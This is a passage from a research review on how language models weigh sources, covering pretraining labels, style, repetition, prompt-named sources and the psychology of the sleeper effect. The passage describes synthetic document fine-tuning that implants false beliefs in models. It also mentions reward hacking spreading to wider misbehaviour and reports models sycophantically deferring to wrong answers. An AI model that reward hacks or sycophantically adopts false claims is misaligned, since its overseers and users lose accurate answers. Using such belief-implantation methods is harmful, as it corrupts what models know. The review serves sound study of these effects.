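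These gains are modest, and the models still failed on most pairs of questions. The web address alone gave most of the improvement in predicting news text. The models did worse on news from a continent that the researchers had left out of training, and no label made up for the missing coverage. In this study, the label helps a model choose between facts that are each true somewhere. A model could do this well and still be unable to tell which of two contradictory reports about the same country is false.

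At least one large released model was pretrained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a line before each training text that gives the text's type, language, domain and source. The developers first trained the model to predict this line along with the text. Later they excluded the line from the loss because they assumed the model had already learned to use it.

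### Benchmark scores and false claims

Benchmarks mostly measure how many correct answers a model can give. Suppose one model absorbs 60% of the true claims in its training text and 20% of the false ones, while another absorbs 70% and 35%. The second model will usually do better on a test of school science because it knows more science. But it is worse at telling true claims from false ones, since the ratio between its two rates is 2 rather than 3. If labels only make training more efficient, they could raise benchmark scores in this way.

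Of the ten benchmarks Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing for false beliefs, because its questions are about common misconceptions. MeCo raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2% to 38.5%, and it also raised scores with two other training corpora. At the other three model sizes, however, the MeCo models scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones.

The ordinary model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% a tenth of the way through training to 35.2% at the end, although it improved on all nine other benchmarks. The model trained with addresses until the end reached 41.0%, well above MeCo, despite a much lower average score. A model can apparently do well on this benchmark partly because it has learned less, including fewer popular misconceptions. The 3.3-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from addresses to reject false claims.

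A respectable label doesn't guarantee accurate text either. Fan and colleagues labeled the prompt "Paris is known for" with the address of a medical news site and used a method that exaggerates the label's influence. The model credited Paris with the discoveries of insulin and X-rays, which were made in Toronto and Würzburg respectively. With a label for fashion blogs, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". In these examples, the label determined the text's subject and style but did little to make it accurate.

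The biographies provide the clearest evidence of selective learning in pretraining, but there the model favored repeated information. The studies of real web text show that labels can help a model learn faster, but not whether it learns more from some sources than from others. Researchers could find out with a test that none of these studies ran. They would take a model pretrained with addresses and train it further on new claims, randomly assigning each claim to the address of an accurate or an inaccurate site. They would then ask the model about the claims with no address in the prompt.

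## Style, consistency and repetition when documents disagree

When two documents contradict each other and neither has a source label, a model is still trained to predict both. The claim it later repeats depends partly on each document's style, how many other documents agree with it, and how plausible the claim was given what the model had already learned. Experiments on these factors only partly support the tag experiment's suggestion that models learn more from sources with a good record.

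### Two biographies of the same invented person

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether writing style affects which of two conflicting claims a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies. Olivia Hamilton, for example, might come from Nanjing in the first version and Paris in the second. The first version appeared in five newspaper-style texts and the second in five novel-style texts. The researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions, then measured how often it gave a short statement of the first version a higher probability than one of the second. A model with no preference would score 50%.

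| Styles compared | Statements on which the model favored the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model favored both formal styles over both informal ones, but the effect was modest and uneven. It preferred the newspaper version to the novel version for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. When the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply favoring text that resembled the test. But the rate for birth dates fell to 57.0%, and the rate for university majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. If the model simply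 treated newspapers as more reliable, it's hard to see why the wording of the test would matter so much for particular facts.

The same researchers also trained the model on each style separately, without any contradictions. It learned faster and ended up more accurate when trained on newspapers and scientific reports. The researchers treat this as another sign of preference, but formal text may be easier to learn from. Their sample newspaper text opens with the date and place of birth, while the novel opens with "Once upon a time" and describes Hamilton as "destined to make a mark".

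The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in another English model and two Chinese ones, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, larger models showed a stronger preference.

### Agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues suggest that models favor formal text because it agreed more often with the rest of the pretraining data, which is what reliability means here. To test this, they opened biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups that always contradicted each other. For some people, the training data also included biographies that named no newspaper, most of which agreed with one group. For the rest, the data contained only the two conflicting reports.

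When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about the remaining people. As the balance tipped toward one group, the model increasingly favored that group's claims. This result closely resembles that of the earlier experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews. The model also learned to use a more abstract cue in a version where every report came from "Global News" and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, indicated which group it belonged to.

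The researchers then applied the method to style. Without extra biographies, the model strongly favored newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the extra biographies supported both equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novels. The disappearance alone might mean that the model had learned neither version well, but poor learning can't explain the reversal. Fine-tuning on a small set of biographies therefore reversed a preference that came from pretraining on a huge corpus.

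This makes it plausible that the original preference also came from agreement, though Li and colleagues did not run the pretraining experiment that would test this. Neither their experiment nor the TechNews experiment can show whether the preference affects what the model stores or only which stored version it repeats.

### Counting every possible wrong answer

Agreement among documents is a good guide to the truth only when errors tend to differ. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The two versions were equally common and had the same format, so neither frequency nor style could favor the correct one.

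The usual test in such studies compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, and this exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose a corpus gives the product of 7 and 8 as 56 half the time and spreads the other half evenly over ten wrong numbers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 50% and each wrong number 5%. The test then finds 56 ten times as likely as the wrong number, although the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the right one.

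In Krestnikov's main corpus, each problem had only one wrong solution, but a model that couldn't remember which error it had seen would spread its probability over similar errors. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

where the sum covers the full list. A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. This is the null value, the score that indicates no preference.

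The choice of measure made a large difference for the model with 86 million parameters:

| Measure | Score | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution's share against all possible errors | 59.0% | 9.0 points |
| Correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus | 77.6% | 27.6 points |
| Share of pairs in which the correct solution had the lower loss per token | 87.4% | 37.4 points |

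The simpler measures thus overstate the preference by a factor of three or four. By those measures, the smaller models also appear to have a strong preference for truth, although their corrected shares were only 18.6% to 44.1%. Small models also assign probability to solutions that never appeared in their training text, so these low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters trained on text without errors gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability. On a second corpus, where each problem had one solution, right or wrong, the preference for truth appeared at 12 million parameters and again reached about 59% at 86 million.

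The corrected measure describes how a model divides its probability among answers, but a user normally sees only one answer. If ten wrong answers share half of the probability, the correct answer will usually be the most probable. Random errors do less damage than consistent ones largely because they split the probability in this way. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on one consistent kind of error.

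### Errors that follow a rule

To produce the consistent errors, Krestnikov applied one false rule to every problem of a given type. Each problem then had only one wrong solution, so the two measures of share are equal. The correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% in the smallest model to 48.8% in the largest. The shares fell below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one's share in the largest model was 49.3%, close to an even split.

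The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs favored the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

The word "compression" in the title refers to a proposed explanation that training favors whatever takes less information to store. Correct mathematics follows a compact set of rules, while a model has to memorize random errors one at a time, so training should favor the truth over random errors. It should not favor the truth over an equally compact false rule, but its preference for the truth should grow as the false rule gets more complicated. Two experiments appeared to support this explanation, but Krestnikov has withdrawn both as evidence.

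The first experiment used more false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, the model favored the correct solution in 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at about 48%, because the second rule had only divided the errors between two answers.

The second experiment used a single false rule, which added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. Longer tables made the rule more complicated. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the wrong answers the table could produce fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over many entries.

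The version with one table entry is an exception to the main finding, because the truth still had a small advantage even though this version is a single consistent rule. This version corrupted only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

A later test on models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters suggests that how predictable the errors are matters more than how complex they are. When the wrong answer was chosen at random from about 17 possibilities, the models gave the correct answer 54% to 57% of the probability. When one visible digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer set by the digit, and the models may simply have become less confident in general. But the test gives no reason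 to expect that larger models will filter out errors with a learnable pattern.

### How many documents support each claim

Once a false claim is consistent, its frequency in the training text strongly affects whether models favor it. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus followed the false rule, the models favored it in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they favored it in 90%. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favor the majority rule in every pair, so these models matched them imperfectly.

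Random errors have to outnumber correct solutions by much more to displace them. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct one a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. The other 63.9% was split among about eight wrong solutions, at roughly 8% each, so the correct solution could be outnumbered four to one and still be the most likely single answer.

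Frequency also matters in ordinary pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this pattern emerges early in training. The pattern does not hold for every fact, however. *LMEnt* (2025) found that during pretraining, models learned some facts that had appeared no more than ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

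A model can still learn a claim that only a minority of documents make. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which real web pages disagree and outside sources support both answers. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. They asked 32 models these questions without letting them search. The best, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52.4% of the time and only one 45.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, it gave no correct answer or gave an incorrect one. Larger models did better. In the Qwen3.5 family, the proportion of responses with both answers rose from 1.7% at 2 billion parameters to 32.3% at 397 billion.

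Pan and colleagues also counted the documents on each side. Models were more likely to recall a fact at all when more documents gave the common account, and their answers were more complete when more documents gave the rarer one. These are correlations, and a model that omits the second account may still have stored it. But the results suggest that a large model can often learn both sides of a disagreement, so we also need to ask which side it will mention.

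### Building a corpus around one false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning tests whether repetition can override a model's existing knowledge. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. One claim was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A language model then proposed types of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 separately for each claim, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

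All the synthetic documents in a run supported the same claim, so any conflicting information came from pretraining. The model typically began to believe the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, it usually accepted the more plausible claims when asked about them directly. More documents continued to strengthen belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. These figures apply to fine-tuning on a single claim and give little indication of how much text someone would need to insert into a pretraining corpus.

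When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents while keeping the amount of training fixed, belief in plausible claims hardly changed. But for one of the least plausible claims, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

To test the effect of variety separately, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked models about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the claim to indirectly related tasks. Training on many versions of one passage may be enough to make a model repeat a claim, but not to make it use the claim in its reasoning.

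How plausible a claim was to the model beforehand also mattered a great deal. Before any fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false options. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted the 24 claims. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) likewise found that, of several measures, the probability a model assigned to a text's key word before training best predicted how far that word would spread into its answers on other subjects.

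A large corpus doesn't guarantee that a belief will affect behavior as expected. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as compatible with good behavior. A model that learns to reward hack can start to misbehave in other ways, and the documents did not prevent this wider misbehavior.

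### Real, invented and missing authorities

Slocum and colleagues also used this method to test whether models trust credible sources more. They cited the tag experiment as the reason for the test, and their results are the most direct challenge to it. They had a language model revise the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

- One version attributed everything to well-known and credible people and institutions.
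- Another used believable but fictional people and institutions.
- A third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility.
- A fourth replaced technical language with everyday language.

The first three versions implanted the false claims equally well. Attributing a claim about baking to a famous culinary school made it no more convincing than attributing it to an invented school or to no one.

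Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, particularly one in which it chose between two technical descriptions of the world. This is only weak evidence that technical language works as a sign of authority, because that test was full of technical terms that the simplified documents left out. The researchers also note that the rewriting often made the documents more generic.

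Other changes had much larger effects. In a separate test, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained giveaways such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly greatly increased belief. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

The type of text made some difference. Plain explanatory passages that directly stated the claim worked less well than documents with a fictional setting, even when the total amount of text was equal. Stating the claim directly helps, but other features of a document also affect how well it works.

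### Possible reasons why credibility made no difference

The cues in the credibility tests may have been too weak. All the sources were respectable, fictional but believable, or missing. None was a tabloid, a conspiracy forum or an institution known for getting things wrong. The tag experiment did include a source that was always wrong, and much of the effect may have come from the model learning to discount it. If models mainly learn which sources to distrust, replacing an unknown institution with a famous one should have little effect.

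The edits also changed names but left most of the writing unchanged, even though style is a model's main clue to the source of unlabeled text. The only edit that substantially changed the style was also the only one that reduced belief. This fits the preference for formal text, but the mismatch with the technical test could also explain it.

The credibility tests also differed from the tag experiment in giving the model no evidence about which sources to trust. Each model saw only one version of the documents, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data confirmed or contradicted them. Any difference would have had to come from what the model had learned about real institutions in pretraining. The null result is therefore limited evidence about whether models can learn a source's track record, but it still counts against the idea that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to believe famous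 sources.

Another reply is that the fine-tuning was too concentrated. Belief in plausible claims is already high after 10,000 documents, so credibility may have had little room to raise it further with the standard 40,000. A comparison at 2,000 documents, where belief is only starting to form, would be more sensitive. However, belief in the least plausible claims had more room to rise, and the researchers report no strong effect of credibility on those either.

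Concentrated training may also damage the knowledge that the test relies on. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, such as the invented "Ondari River", were real or fictional. An eight-billion-parameter model became noticeably worse at this after fine-tuning on synthetic documents about a single false fact. If the same happened to the larger Llama model, it might have become less able to tell a real university from an invented one as training went on.

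The effect in the tag experiment may depend on artificial data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. The researchers trained four models on contradictory facts, then tried to change which version each model gave by copying internal activity from a second model that had seen only one version. In Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, copying the most effective layer changed 58.6% of answers when the facts came from invented biographies and 27.4% when they were about real subjects. The other three models showed the same pattern.

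Pham and colleagues partly attribute the gap to attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text. Heads that specialized in one of the two competing facts were far more common with the invented biographies. A model may therefore handle conflicts between invented facts in a few separable parts, while its handling of real ones is spread across more of the model. Even their real-world dataset was partly artificial, because they created the contradictions by replacing the original facts with alternatives. Their experiment did not involve sources, so it can't show that the tag effect would disappear in ordinary text, but it is a reason not to assume the effect would be as strong there.

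## How models judge sources named in the prompt

If training teaches a model which sources to trust, the model should be able to use that knowledge when a prompt names a source. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put a claim and its source in the prompt and record whether the model's answer changes. These experiments provide evidence about what models know about sources and whether they use that knowledge. They don't show how strongly a model absorbs a claim in training, because reading a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

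### News sites with good and bad reputations

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site had given a figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the correct answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The researchers measured belief change as the distance between the model's first and second answers.

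The 132 news sites were real, and their reliability scores came from earlier work that combined several sets of ratings. "Reliable" here means that outside raters judged a site to be factually accurate, and such judgments are open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares a model's trust in news outlets with the ratings of one service, Media Bias/Fact Check, which it describes as contested and centered on the English-speaking world.

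The rank correlation between belief change and a site's reliability was 0.03. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 if reliability made no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness, but the correlation with a site's popularity was also very weak, at 0.07.

These correlations may understate the effect of the source, because they pool questions whose answers differ enormously in size. A small revision to a large national statistic counts as a bigger change than a complete reversal on a question about everyday objects. A second measure in the study avoids this problem by comparing two sites on the same question, with the same degree of error in the claim. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Ties count as half, which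 pulls this figure toward 50%, but a strong effect is still unlikely.

Perhaps the models treated the claims as hearsay, since they had only the user's word that the claims came from the site. To check this, the researchers told two models that a web search had confirmed the site's answer, or showed them the claim as a search result. The results were similar. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) found that hearsay wording modestly reduces the effect of new information. New information moved the models' probabilities by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and how the researcher ran it. Introducing the information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 set-ups.

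Larger and newer models were no better at distinguishing between news sites. GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models at moving toward correct claims and away from false ones, but its correlation with reliability was 0.032, almost the same as the 0.030 of the much weaker GPT-4o mini. None of the 13 is newer than GPT-5, from 2025, so more recent models may do better.

### Ratings that models can give but hardly use

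A model may ignore reliability because it doesn't know which sites are reliable or because it doesn't apply what it knows. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer, and told them to change their first answer more for more reliable sites. The ratings correlated with the outside scores at 0.41. This suggests that the models had moderately accurate knowledge of the sites' reliability, but that knowledge had almost no effect on their answers to the ordinary prompt.

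With the new instructions, the correlation between belief change and the models' own ratings was 0.46, which suggests that models can use their ratings to some extent. But the correlation between belief change and the outside scores rose only to 0.089.

The figure of 0.46 probably overstates how much the ratings guided the answers, because the models had already seen the claim when they rated the site. A model that found a claim implausible could have given the site a low rating and also kept its original answer, whatever the site's reputation. This would explain why belief change tracked the models' ratings much better than it tracked the outside scores. Asking for the ratings in a separate conversation, before the model sees any claim, would give a cleaner test.

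### Institutions, individuals and repeated text

Models distinguish between broad types of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers also invented the sources, so a model could judge them only by type. They then measured how much adding source labels to the tables changed the model's probabilities.

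Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media accounts. Government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. All the models tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The sources had no track records, so these preferences reflect what the models had learned about types of source.

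This helps reconcile the study with the near-zero result for real news sites. A government agency's name reveals what kind of source it is, while telling two news sites apart requires knowledge of each one. Schuster and colleagues also put the two sources in direct conflict, which may make the difference between them more noticeable than a single site's disagreement with the model's own answer.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for institutions. When a social media account's table appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favored the social media version. The extra copy shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points, although it came from the same account and so added no evidence.

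Two more tests show that repeating the text mattered much more than the number of sources. When two different accounts supported the same claim in separate tables, the average shift was 34 points, about the same as when one account was repeated. When a single table named both accounts, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed nearly four-fifths of the effect of repetition.

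A model's stated preference between sources can also differ from the preference it shows in its choices. The researchers asked each model which of two sources was more credible and compared the answer with its choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one shown. In 139 others, it was in the same direction but significantly stronger. Asking a model which sources are credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which claims it will repeat.

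### Instructions to ignore poor sources

*The SMeL Test* from August 2025 checked whether models could ignore an unreliable source when told to. The researchers wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one task, the only document that answered the question was attributed to the message board 4chan, a fan fiction site or an unknown author. The researchers told the model in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had no reliable information.

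OpenAI's o3 gave an answer anyway in 99% to 100% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, did so in 37% of cases when the named source was 4chan, 47% when it was the unknown author and 71% when it was fan fiction. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

The models did much better when a good source contradicted the bad one. When the prompt included an encyclopedia or newspaper article alongside the 4chan document, o3 gave the better source's answer in 97% to 99% of cases. It could evidently tell the sources apart, but it used this mainly to choose between two answers and rarely rejected an answer when no other was available.

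Summaries gave mixed results. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a fan fiction story in its reasoning as creative writing and not a factual source. A few paragraphs later, its summary included a grant program that appeared only in that story. A model can therefore identify a source as unreliable and still repeat its claims.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a similar gap in how models judge the content of claims. Six models criticized a claim with impossible statistics when they reviewed it alone, though they also criticized valid claims. When one of four sources made the same claim, the models chose that source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time. They chose it only 7% to 36% of the time when its claim had minimal support instead, so the impossible statistics made the source more persuasive.

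### Sources with a stated track record

A prompt can also state how accurate a source has been, so the model needs no prior knowledge of it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) with four recent models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

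These results count against the general claim that models ignore reliability, but a model can resist bad advice without judging sources well. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so Opus also rejected many correct ones.

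Models differ widely in how much a source's stated accuracy affects whether they follow it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compares sources described as right 20% and 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed 1.3% of the wrong answers from sources described as 20% accurate and 58.6% from those described as 90% accurate. For a Claude model, the figures were 2.6% and 20.3%. The stated accuracy made little difference to a GPT model and a Qwen model, although the Qwen model followed more than a quarter of the wrong answers at either level.

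The clearest sign of failure is a response to a source that the prompt describes as useless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested two small models on questions with four options. The prompt said that a predictor was right with probability *r*, and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its choice of an option should multiply the odds of that option by

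3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At 25%, the predictor is no better than guessing and its choice should have no effect. At 0%, its choice should rule the option out. The table shows how often the models gave the option that the predictor had chosen:

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct change in the odds | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | None | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | Multiply by 0 | 73% | 79% |
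| 25% | None | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | Multiply by 3 | 72% | 87% |
| 95% | Multiply by 57 | 75% | 94% |

Both models moved strongly toward the option chosen by a predictor that the prompt said was never right, even though this meant the option was certainly wrong. Gemma moved almost as much as it did for a predictor that was right 95% of the time. The models could move away from an option when the wording was direct, such as when the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* that option. They apparently failed to work out what a low accuracy implied.

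Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" greatly reduced its influence but left a small average shift toward its answer. Warning the model not to rely on a retrieved document also weakened, but did not remove, the effect of the hint inside it. Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for following hints during training could produce this remaining influence, and they reproduced it in a small artificial model. They tested the stated accuracies only on models that are small by current standards, so larger models may handle an uninformative source better.

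A claim in the prompt can also influence a model's answers to questions it was sure about. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading text in the prompt reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%.

### Holding on to a report when the evidence changes

A model may discount a weak source at first but then hold on to its claim too long, or do the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both the initial judgment and the later revision using a coin with an unknown bias. The prompt gave a source's estimate of the probability of heads and the share of its past reports that had been accurate, either 95% or 55%. The researchers then added the results of 16 new tosses. An ideal observer would give the weaker source less weight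 from the start and drop its estimate once the tosses contradicted it.

Of the six models tested, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both. For every 10-point rise in the reported probability, its own estimate rose by 9.9 points with the better source and 8.2 with the weaker one. After the new tosses, it retained 83% of the better source's influence and 45% of the weaker source's. But it initially discounted the weaker source by less than a fifth, which is small for a source that is right only slightly more than half the time.

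The other models fell short in different ways. Qwen3-8B initially accepted both sources equally but abandoned the weaker one faster when the tosses disagreed. Gemma-3-12B discounted the weaker source but didn't drop its claim. Llama-3.1-8B did neither, and its estimate stayed with the report after all 16 tosses.

How firmly a model seemed to trust the report depended on the question. The researchers had asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. When they instead asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which has the same correct answer when expressed as a percentage, Llama-3.1-8B did revise its estimate. The other five models moved away from the reported estimate 3 to 29 times more easily when shown new tosses.

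## Forgetting where a claim came from, in models and in people

When a claim and its source are both in the prompt, a model can take the source into account. After training on a claim, it usually has to answer without the source in the prompt. People are in a similar position when they recall something they read weeks ago. Psychologists have studied how such delays affect belief since the 1940s. Their best-known finding is the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first discounted because of its source becomes more persuasive over time.

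The idea came from research on a US Army film during the Second World War. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts that the difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. One proposed explanation was that the soldiers at first distrusted the motives behind the film, but later remembered its content and forgot who had made it.

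### The Yale experiment of 1951

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this explanation on history students at Yale. The students first filled out what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked them to rate the trustworthiness of many publications and writers. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to the class as a guest lecturer and had them read four short articles on current controversies.

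Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The text was the same under either name. Every student read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones.

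The students answered questions about the articles right after reading them and again four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions, which gave 122 readings for each kind of source. The researchers measured net opinion change, the percentage of cases in which a student moved toward the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Measure | Trusted sources | Distrusted sources |
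|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change right after reading | +23.0% | +6.6% |
| Further net change over four weeks | −10.7% | +7.4% |
| Total after four weeks | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Factual questions right after reading | 84.0% correct | 81.5% correct |
| Factual questions after four weeks | 64.5% correct | 66.7% correct |

The students learned and remembered the facts about equally well from both kinds of source. They accepted an article's conclusion less when they distrusted its source, but this difference had disappeared after four weeks.

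The rise for distrusted sources was small, a net gain of nine cases out of 122, and it didn't occur on every topic. For an article about the future of movie theaters, agreement fell over the four weeks whether the source was *Fortune* magazine or a gossip columnist. Because every student read articles on all four topics, the experiment couldn't show how opinions on a topic would have changed without an article.

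The results also raised a problem for the explanation, because after four weeks students could still name the source in 55% to 77% of cases, depending on whether they had trusted it and agreed with it beforehand. Recall was lowest for distrusted sources they had disagreed with, which is where a sleeper effect would occur. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the effect can occur when the source no longer comes to mind as people think about the topic, even if they could still name it. Later researchers called this the dissociation hypothesis.

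### Two kinds of sleeper effect

Much of the later dispute was about what counts as a sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who distrusted the source come to agree with the message more over time, and their agreement increases more than that of people who never received it. In a relative sleeper effect, the difference in agreement between people who trusted the source and people who distrusted it shrinks, which can happen just because those who trusted it come to agree less.

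The relative effect is much easier to find. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, pointed out that no study after the original Army research had reported a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source by itself. Hovland and Weiss, for instance, had tested the difference between the rise for distrusted sources and the fall for trusted ones.

Gillig and Greenwald ran seven experiments with 656 people. The messages argued against penicillin or routine medical checkups, or in favor of massive doses of vitamin C. In some experiments, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. Agreement with distrusted sources stayed about the same after 10 to 14 days, although the combined data had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale. Agreement with trusted sources fell among people who had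 not received counterarguments beforehand. They argued that such a decline could explain the earlier findings without any sleeper effect.

*The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973), a review from the previous year, had also found little support for the effect, which appeared only under restrictive conditions and in people with particular personality traits.

Gruder (1978), in *Empirical Tests of the Absolute Sleeper Effect*, replied that most studies had not tested the effect fairly. A fair test needs a message that is persuasive by itself and a discounting cue strong enough to cancel its effect at first. A discounting cue is any information that gives people a reason to reject a message, such as a distrusted author's name or a note that the message is false. The link between the message and the cue must then weaken while the message is still somewhat persuasive. Gruder's team found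 an absolute sleeper effect with an article against the four-day work week, but not with one about turning right at red lights.

### When the cue comes after the message

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments run to find a procedure that reliably produced the effect. In the first 16, people read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions later in the same session. The last experiment repeated Gruder's work-week study with a six-week delay.

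The researchers concluded that a sleeper effect appears when people do the following:

1. They pick out the important arguments as they read.
2. They receive the discounting cue after the message.
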